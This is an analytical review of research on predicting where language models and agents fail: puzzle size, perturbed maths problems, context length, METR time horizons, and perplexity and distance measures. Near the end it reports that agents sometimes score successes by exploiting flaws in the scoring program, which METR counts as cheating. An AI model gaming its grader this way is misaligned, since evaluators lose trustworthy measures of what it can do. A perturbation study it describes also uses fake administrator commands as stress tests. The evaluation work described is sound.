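River Crossing results can mislead if the boat's capacity changes along with the number of pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Plotting failure against the number of pairs alone would therefore make large puzzles look easier than medium ones. Shojaee and colleagues also increased the boat's capacity from two people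 to three when they went from three pairs to four, so their results don't isolate the effect of the number of pairs either.

### How small errors can look like a collapse

Accuracy can appear to collapse as a puzzle gets larger even if the model's error rate per move stays the same. Suppose a model gets 1% of moves wrong in the Tower of Hanoi. Its chance of completing L moves without an error is 0.99 to the power L, which declines smoothly as L grows. But the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so accuracy falls steeply when plotted against the number of disks: the model would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 53% with 6, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and under 1% with 9.

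The true pattern is less simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so the risk per move isn't constant. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant risk per step fits poorly. They propose that small errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, build up over a long task until they exceed a threshold. Under their assumptions, the accuracy at length c is the chance that the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables stays below q/(rc²). Here r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of ways an answer can go wrong. For q = 2 this simplifies to

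accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, chosen only for illustration, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

The researchers compared the formula with results from about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For Tower of Hanoi, they always used 10 disks and varied only how many of the opening moves the model had to list, which isolates the number of moves better than adding disks does. They also shuffled the disk labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and gave the model a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased, closely following the formula's curve.

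Shojaee and colleagues also found that supplying the solution procedure didn't prevent the collapse, and concluded that the models are poor at following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the same pattern to small random errors that accumulate. An evaluator can use the curve within the range of lengths already tested without knowing which explanation is right.

The formula fitted most of the tasks but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When Raju and Netrapalli prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, the model's errors fitted the formula. They suspect that without the procedure, the model switches between methods at different lengths. If so, a single property predicts failure well only while the model keeps using the same method, which an evaluator usually can't check in advance.

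### Newer models on the same kind of puzzle

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube, and tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell steeply, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that differed between puzzles. Better performance on one puzzle didn't carry over to others. The newest of these models came out in late 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the thresholds themselves are probably out of date.

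They define the threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest. Every declining curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the decline is abrupt. They also treat an abrupt decline as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than carrying out a procedure. But in the 1% example above, accuracy falls steeply even though the model follows the right procedure with occasional slips.

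### Changing the wording and surroundings of a fixed problem

The puzzle experiments increase the size of the problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) instead alters 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, at five levels of severity. Six of these types of change keep the correct answer the same. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer or point out the flaw.

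A language model generated 5,673 altered problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks, such as whether the original numbers were still there. For most families of alterations, Golsefid set the severity level by measuring how much of the text had changed, not by how much change she had requested. For conflicting instructions, the levels range from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator command.

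She defines the collapse point as the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. A dash in the table means the model's accuracy never fell that far.

| Family of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
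| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding with related material | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The severity at which a model breaks depends on the family. GPT-4o mini withstood the heaviest paraphrasing but broke at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. The order of the models also changes. Phi-4-mini had the lowest accuracy on the original problems, 72% against 89% for GPT-4o mini, yet it withstood irrelevant sentences and padding while GPT-4o mini didn't. Part of this could come from the 80% rule, which allows a weaker model to fall to a lower absolute accuracy.

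Averaging over the families hides these differences. For o4-mini, overall accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, but that average describes almost none of the items in it. At level 5, o4-mini was still above 78% in each of the five families where it never collapsed, but it recognised only 7% to 8% of the questions that rest on an impossible premise. The five levels of the unanswerable family are different kinds of question, such as ones with missing information or an invented entity, rather than degrees of severity. Golsefid numbers them only for consistency.

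The comparison between models is less controlled than the comparison between levels, because GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only a final answer. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge for the unanswerable questions. All the problems are school mathematics, so the study can't show whether the same families of change would be harmful in other subjects.

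### Making the text longer without changing the task

Padding a problem with related material makes it longer, but the extra sentences may also distract the model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of length from that of distraction. They split short tasks into the information needed and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were school mathematics, exam questions, short programming problems and adding three numbers from a list of 50.

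With essays as filler, a model might fail because it can't find the relevant passage. The researchers checked this by asking the models to repeat the original problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly repeated 970 of 1,000 exam questions at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%.

They then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left only the distance between the information and the question. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original tasks, followed by the change in percentage points for each amount of masked filler.

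| Model and task | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, school mathematics | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, school mathematics | 64.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | −7.3 | −8.5 | −10.4 | −7.9 |

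This is strong evidence that length alone can cause failures in these two models. A correlation between prompt length and failure on an ordinary benchmark could not establish that. Shortening the input also helps. Du and colleagues had Mistral first copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone, which raised its accuracy on mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essay filler from 35.5% to 66.7%.

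The size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the task. The same 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's accuracy by 50 points on adding three numbers but by 20 on school mathematics. Blank space affected larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers perfectly at every length, and Gemini's accuracy on school mathematics rose by 6 to 9 points. Evaluators therefore can't infer much about the risk of failure from the fact that a prompt has 30,000 tokens unless they also know the model and the task.

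### No common scale between families

Within a family, failure usually rises with the property the researcher varies, although not at every step. For example, Llama's accuracy on adding three numbers was higher with 15,000 masked tokens than with 7,500. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, particularly on small test sets. An evaluator who has tested a model on several sizes of a puzzle can reasonably estimate its failure rate at a size in between, provided the answer format, prompt and other rules stay the same.

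Different task families can have different failure rates even when the number is the same. Raju and Netrapalli found that all three of their models did worse at adding binary numbers than at adding decimal numbers with the same number of digits. The prompt can matter as much as the task. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat multiplication as multiplying polynomials, it outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro given an ordinary prompt. They have to fit the parameters r and q again for each model and prompt, so a curve for multiplication doesn't give the curve for list reversal.

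In terms of the Rasch formula, each task family has its own function f that converts the property into a difficulty. Choosing f requires attempts at tasks from that family and a generator that can produce those tasks at several sizes. The 500 new programming tasks aren't versions of one task and have no size setting, so their evaluator needs a number that means roughly the same thing for very different kinds of work.

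## Human completion time as a predictor of agent failure

The time a skilled person needs for a task comes closest to a single number that can predict failure across different kinds of tasks. It can describe a bug fix, a data-cleaning script or a machine-learning project, whereas a count of disks or digits applies to only one family of tasks. METR, a research non-profit, uses human time to measure how capable AI agents are, and its results on software tasks are the best evidence that one number can predict failure.

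### From human times to a failure curve

Kwa and colleagues, who developed the method at METR, began with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 take between 1 and 30 seconds. One of them is to choose which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does it. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours each.

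Professionals with about five years of relevant experience did most of the tasks while being timed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, whereas an ordinary average would give 75.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times inside a scaffold that let it run Python and Bash commands. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, success meant reaching a threshold that represented human performance.

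The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, and h and β are estimated for each model. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The formula resembles the Rasch formula, but the logarithm of human time replaces the fitted difficulty, and each model has its own slope β. Because the tasks have no parameters of their own, an evaluator can predict the failure rate on a new task once someone has timed it. Kwa and colleagues also weight each task in a group of n similar tasks by 1/√n, which keeps large groups from dominating the fit.

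A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks new results, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

### Reading failure rates off the curve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 on these tasks. At that slope, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

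A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The predicted success rate is σ(1.2) = 77%, and the predicted failure rate is 23%. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the predicted failure rate is 77%.

The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 80% success. The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. For someone who can tolerate one failure in five, this model is suitable only for tasks that take a human up to about 12 minutes, even though its 50% horizon is an hour. This fivefold gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

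The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. METR adds that even the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the middle and the ends of the data separately.

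The logistic shape of the curve is an assumption. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes an exponential alternative, in which the agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. The chance of success is 2^(−t/h), where t is the human completion time and h is the horizon. With the same 60-minute horizon, predicted failure is 16% on the 15-minute task and 94% on the 4-hour task, against 23% and 77% under the logistic curve. The two curves agree only at the horizon, so the choice between them matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than that.

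Human time is also less useful when the tasks are similar in length. If the 500 new programming tasks all take people between 30 minutes and 2 hours, the logistic curve predicts failure rates from 35% to 65%. An evaluator could use those predictions to estimate the overall failure rate, but not to identify tasks that the agent is almost certain to pass or fail.

### How much of the difficulty time explains

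Human completion time strongly predicts agent failure on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of a task's human completion time explained 80% to 83% of the variation between tasks in the average success rate of all their models. Few numbers that an evaluator can obtain before any model attempts a task are likely to predict failure as well.

Part of the correlation's strength comes from combining three collections of very different difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of its attempts at the tasks that take people a few seconds, 58% of those on HCAST and 4% of those on the eight-hour research problems. GPT-4o succeeded in 98%, 30% and 0%. Someone who knew only which collection a task came from could already predict much of the variation. Predicting which 40-minute tasks a model is likely to fail is harder, and the overall R² gives little indication of how well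 that can be done.

The close fit between human time and latent difficulty in *BRIDGE* adds little independent support, because it also comes from METR's tasks. The paper's better test uses Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions. The researchers fitted difficulties to models' results on several benchmarks together, converted them to minutes using METR's tasks, and compared these estimates with how long the first human solver had taken on each puzzle. The estimates were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the puzzles, but the R² was 0.45, compared with 0.81 on METR's tasks. The researchers left out puzzles that no model had solved, which narrows the range of difficulty and probably lowers the R² somewhat.

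Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether difficulty really rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's enlarged collection of 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. In place of the straight line they fitted a flexible curve f that can only rise, shared by all the models:

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

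where α is the model's ability. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task is therefore barely harder for models than a 3-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours also multiplies the time by ten, and that makes a task much harder.

They tested the curve on held-out groups of related tasks, using Brier score, log loss and two measures of the horizon's accuracy, each with three ways of weighting tasks. The curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 resulting scores. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual models, it was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the curve and the line nearly coincide. An evaluator of current models therefore loses little accuracy by using METR's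 straight line, if the tasks are long enough to be difficult for those models.

METR's published horizons are also almost the same thing as Rasch abilities. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their fitted abilities to match the horizons, the R² was 0.996. So the straight-line method ranks models well even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful.

### Tasks of equal length with unequal risks

When a model succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length, its failure rate can still vary widely among those tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's tracker reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

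Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, the third of the tasks that it neither always passes nor always fails. A predictor that uses only human completion time gives every task a failure risk of about 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that used each task's true failure rate would score 0.25 on the mixed tasks and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.08. So about two thirds of the error comes from differences between tasks that take people similar times, and using some other description of the tasks might reduce that part.

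The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if human completion time alone determined each model's chance of success on a task, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts. The actual share was 83%.

Kwa and colleagues tried to find out what else matters. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, which are ways in which real work tends to be less tidy than a benchmark. Among other things, the raters had to judge whether:

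- the task comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified
- success depends on a resource that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses
- a moderately competent person could easily make a mistake that can't be undone
- the environment changes while the agent works
- the instructions leave out part of how the result will be scored

Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors, adding one point for each factor present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers think a task like writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

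They then subtracted the success rate predicted from human time from the observed rate and compared the difference with the messiness score. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time did not. In the worked example, a 15-minute task three points messier than average would have a predicted failure rate of about 47% instead of 23%.

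This is decent evidence that human time misses something predictable about agent failure, but the size of the effect is less certain. Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they already expected to trouble current models, so the list may work less well for later ones. They also didn't report a test on held-out tasks. Messier tasks tend to be longer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Still, the gap between messier and cleaner tasks didn't disappear as models improved. On tasks of under an hour, success rates for both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

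### Outside software

In July 2025, METR's cross-domain study applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions and computer use. METR ran almost no new tests and used published scores instead. For benchmarks with scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard tasks, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. For those with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

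METR also dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if human time predicted failure too weakly on it. The rule applied when more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Even at a slope of exactly 0.25, human time is a fairly weak predictor. For a model with a 60-minute horizon, predicted failure is 38% on a 15-minute task and 62% on a 4-hour task, which is sixteen times as long, and the 80% horizon is 77 seconds.

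| Benchmark | Measure of length | Relationship with failure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | Human time | Average slope about 0.6, similar for weak and strong models |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Human time | Slope well above 0.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Human time | Apparently strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Weak: Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes |
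| CG-Bench (questions about videos) | Length of the relevant clips | None detected for GPT-4o-mini |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Price of the job | No significant correlation for o1 |

The three clearest failures don't really test human time, because they use video length or price in its place. A person can skip to the right scene, so a question about an hour-long video may take less than an hour to answer, and METR found no human times for these questions. Price tracks working time more closely, and METR says it still can't explain why price predicts so little on SWE-Lancer.

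METR's explanation for the videos is that a long task is risky when many steps must all go right. A question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short one. For the same reason, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

Even where human time predicts failure within each domain, tasks that take humans equally long can have very different failure rates across domains. METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use, where the agent works with screens and a mouse, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. If the model in the worked example has a computer-use horizon 50 times shorter, at 72 seconds, its predicted failure rate on a 15-minute computer task is 90% rather than 23%. These estimates are rough because METR had to assume the slope for computer use.

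A later study, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), examined computer use task by task. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 108 office and professional workflows, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two annotators recorded a time for each task, and the researchers called tasks under 30 minutes easy for humans and tasks over 2 hours hard. They called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points.

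| Human difficulty | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% |

Human completion time clearly helps predict agent failure here, but a short time is a poor guarantee of success. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. The researchers attribute this to what the tasks demand. For example, a person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. The percentages for the tasks that were easy for people are all multiples of one ninth, so there may be as few as nine such tasks. In that case, the 44.4% could easily be off by 15 points or more.

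The researchers conclude that time horizons transfer only partially to computer use. Human time looks like a better predictor when their new benchmark is compared with their earlier one. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes people about two minutes, and 20.6% on the new benchmark, where the median is 48 times longer. Its log-odds of success therefore fell by about 0.53 per doubling of human time, close to the 0.6 on METR's software tasks. The match could be a coincidence, since the benchmarks differ in more than task length. But it suggests that human time may predict the failure rate of a whole test set better than it predicts which of its tasks will fail.

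Human completion time may be a worse predictor of AI failure across the wider economy. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on a broad range of work tasks. Physical work fits the pattern even less well. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

### Whose time to measure

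How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own pending software changes to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. This makes sense because agents, like the contractors, start without knowing the code.

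The difference between a maintainer's time and a newcomer's is large enough to make a prediction badly wrong. Suppose a maintainer says a bug takes 10 minutes to fix. For the model with the 60-minute horizon, the predicted failure rate is 17%. If a newcomer would need between 50 minutes and 3 hours, the prediction should instead be between 46% and 72%, because the agent is in a position more like the newcomer's.

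A curve fitted on measured completion times is also likely to be wrong when applied to guessed ones. Annotators labelled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the time they thought an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. When METR had people do four of the tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Partly because of such errors, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes respectively.

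Asking a language model to estimate completion time is cheaper but hasn't worked well so far. In the *BRIDGE* tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated from task descriptions how long an expert would take. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks. On Cybench, their estimates were consistently too high but put the puzzles in roughly the right order, which would still help someone who only wants to rank tasks by risk.

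Even with careful timing, the estimated human completion time depends on how attempts are averaged and whether failed ones count. According to METR's note, an ordinary average would give times about 25% longer than the geometric mean does. METR also ignores failed human attempts, because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to models. Counting a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours would increase the estimates further.

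### Long tasks and disputed successes

The method is weakest for the newest models, because METR has too few tasks that are difficult for them. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its tracker in December 2025, the estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes could be anywhere from 22% to 70%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

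The times of the long tasks are also the least certain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate, and METR says in its note that this is true of most of the longer tasks. METR argues that random errors in the times hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. That argument holds for the trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants the failure rate on a single task listed at 10 hours that might really take 5 or 20.

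The curve also might not continue the same way beyond the tasks METR has. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could have another flat stretch among tasks longer than a day, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal it.

Modelling mistakes have had less effect. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions from the same month. At a slope of 0.6, a 20% cut raises a predicted failure rate of 50% to about 55%.

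The predicted failure rate depends far more on what counts as a success. Agents sometimes pass without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for such cases, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. With a slope of 0.6, these horizons imply failure rates of about 57%, 22% and 8% on the same 16-hour task.

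A stricter definition of success gives a shorter horizon. According to METR's tracker, agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points. Using the share of points as the success rate would make the horizon about six times longer, assuming METR's average slope. An evaluator who uses a published horizon therefore has to apply the same definition of success to the new tasks or refit the curve.

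## Length, perplexity, entropy and distance from familiar data

Nobody has timed people on the 500 new programming tasks, but the evaluator has the text of each task. Within minutes, software can measure how long the text is, how well a language model predicts it, and how closely it resembles text that the model handles well.

Length is the simplest of these numbers, but a token count alone gives little information about the risk of failure, because the padding in Du and colleagues' experiments hurt some models and tasks far more than others. Length also complicates the other numbers, because any score that rises with length will look like a good predictor if the failed items happen to be longer than the rest.

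### Four formulas

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The *surprisal* of a token is −ln P, where P is that probability. For a text of L tokens s₁, …, s_L, perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ ln P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁))

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Some papers use the average log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity.

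Token entropy looks at all the tokens that could have come next:

entropy = −(1/L) Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ln P(v | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where v runs over the model's whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one word a 97% chance and three others 1% each. The entropy at that position is low, about 0.17, whichever word follows. If one of the 1% words follows, however, its surprisal is 4.6, which raises the perplexity.

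Distances need a reference collection of familiar texts. The evaluator converts each text into a vector, for example by averaging a model's internal activations over the tokens. If f(x) is the vector of the new text and z₁, …, z_k are the k reference vectors closest to it, the nearest-neighbour distance is

(1/k) Σ ‖f(x) − zⱼ‖

though some researchers use only the distance to the k-th neighbour. The Mahalanobis distance compares the text with the collection as a whole:

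√((f(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here μ is the average of the reference vectors and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. A point 10 units from the average then has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 10 if it lies in the second.

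All four numbers could track failure because a model has had more practice with common kinds of text, so it should make more mistakes on text that is hard to predict or far from the familiar collection. But unusual text isn't necessarily difficult. A simple sum in archaic spelling is unusual text but an easy problem, while a request to multiply two eight-digit numbers is ordinary text but a hard problem for a model without a calculator.

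### Early evidence that rare text causes errors

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, gave models many wordings of the same instruction. Across a wide range of tasks, wordings with lower perplexity tended to produce higher accuracy. This helps someone choose a prompt for a fixed task. But the study compared instructions rather than questions, so it doesn't establish that perplexity can identify the questions a model will fail.

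*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examines the rarity of the task and the correct answer as well as the input. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was identical. Models also did better on a common version of the cipher than on a rare one. Several of the same researchers later found that o1, an early reasoning model, made fewer errors but still did better when the answer was likely text.

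The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the answer. This makes failures harder to predict, because only someone who already has the correct answer can compute its probability. A user with a new question can't do this, though someone with a benchmark's answer key could, without running the model on the tasks.

### What an average over the prompt loses

*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tests whether the probabilities of a prompt's tokens predict errors. Seven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, judged whether a phrase in a sentence was literal or figurative. The five datasets cover idioms, metaphors and metonymy (using a word for something associated with it, such as "Washington" for the US government).

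They trained classifiers to predict each model's errors from three kinds of input. The simplest was the average log-likelihood. The second was a set of eight numbers, consisting of the sentence's average and maximum values for surprisal, entropy and two related measures. The third added features of the tokens in and around the phrase in question, such as whether surprisal jumps just after it. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, with a small neural network as the classifier. The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged items that were errors with the share of errors the classifier flagged. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 means the classifier caught no errors.

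| Input to the classifier | Idioms | Metaphors (MOH-X) | Metaphors (TroFi) | Metonymy (names) | Metonymy (common nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.8 | 0 |
| Eight sentence features | 5.7 | 9.5 | 26.1 | 88.3 | 33.5 |
| Features of the phrase and its surroundings | 27.6 | 11.8 | 35.2 | 84.2 | 40.4 |

The average failed on four of the five datasets, and the more detailed features caught some of the errors. But with logistic regression instead of the neural network, the eight features did practically no better than the average for this model. For some smaller models, the average was as good as the eight features. On idioms, for example, both scored 74.8 for Llama-3.2-3B with logistic regression.

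F1 may exaggerate the contrast. A classifier usually flags an item when its predicted risk passes a threshold. If errors are rare, every predicted risk may stay below the threshold, and F1 is then 0 even if the predictor ranks the items usefully. If a model nearly always fails, a classifier can get a high F1 by flagging every item. On common-noun metonymy, every single-number predictor scored 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B, which is the score that flagging every item would give if the model were wrong 97.8% of the time. So the zeros don't prove that the average is uninformative. But the classifiers all faced the same errors, and the gains from adding detail are large enough to suggest that the average discards something useful about figurative language.

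### Different versions of the same problem

Perplexity predicted errors poorly in a larger test that also included distances. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) used templates, which are problems whose names, objects and numbers can change while the solution steps stay the same. They took 100 templates from each of three subjects and generated 1,000 versions of each template. The table gives AUROC for predicting Llama-3.1-8B's errors.

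| Number | Computed from | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Prompt | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Token entropy | Prompt | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | Response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Token entropy | Response | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest correct response | Response | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance to the closest correct response | Response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
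| Mahalanobis distance from correct responses | Response | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Prompt perplexity and entropy predicted failures about as well as guessing. The test was demanding because Mondorf and colleagues calculated AUROC within each template and then averaged the results. This measures how well a number distinguishes versions of the same problem, such as one with 12 shrimps a minute and one with 15, rather than hard problems from easy ones. Perplexity could still do better on a benchmark of unrelated questions, though part of the improvement might come from recognising the subject.

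The distances predicted errors well, but they describe the model's response rather than the test input. For each new version, the model answers first, and the researchers then compare its answer with up to 200 correct answers it gave to other versions of the same template. An answer with a wrong step naturally looks different from correct ones, so the distance is closer to an error detector than to a descriptor available before the attempt, although it doesn't require the correct answer to the new version. The method also works without access to the model's internals, because edit distance, which counts how many words, numbers and symbols must change to turn one answer into another, did almost as well.

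A distance computed from the prompt alone would be more useful for predicting failure before the model responds. Mondorf and colleagues compute one by averaging the vectors of the prompt's tokens and comparing the result with prompts the model answered correctly. They describe it as less predictive than the response distance, and across all seven of their models, prompt-based measures did substantially worse than response-based ones.

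The search for difficult versions uses prompt distance as a first filter that takes little compute. It changes one name or number at a time, keeps some of the candidates whose prompts are farthest from the familiar ones and some random candidates, runs the model on these, and continues from the versions with the largest response distances. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the versions the search explored than on the original mathematics problems, but only 2.2% lower on an equal number of random versions. A random sample can therefore understate how bad the worst cases are, though it is the right sample for estimating the average.

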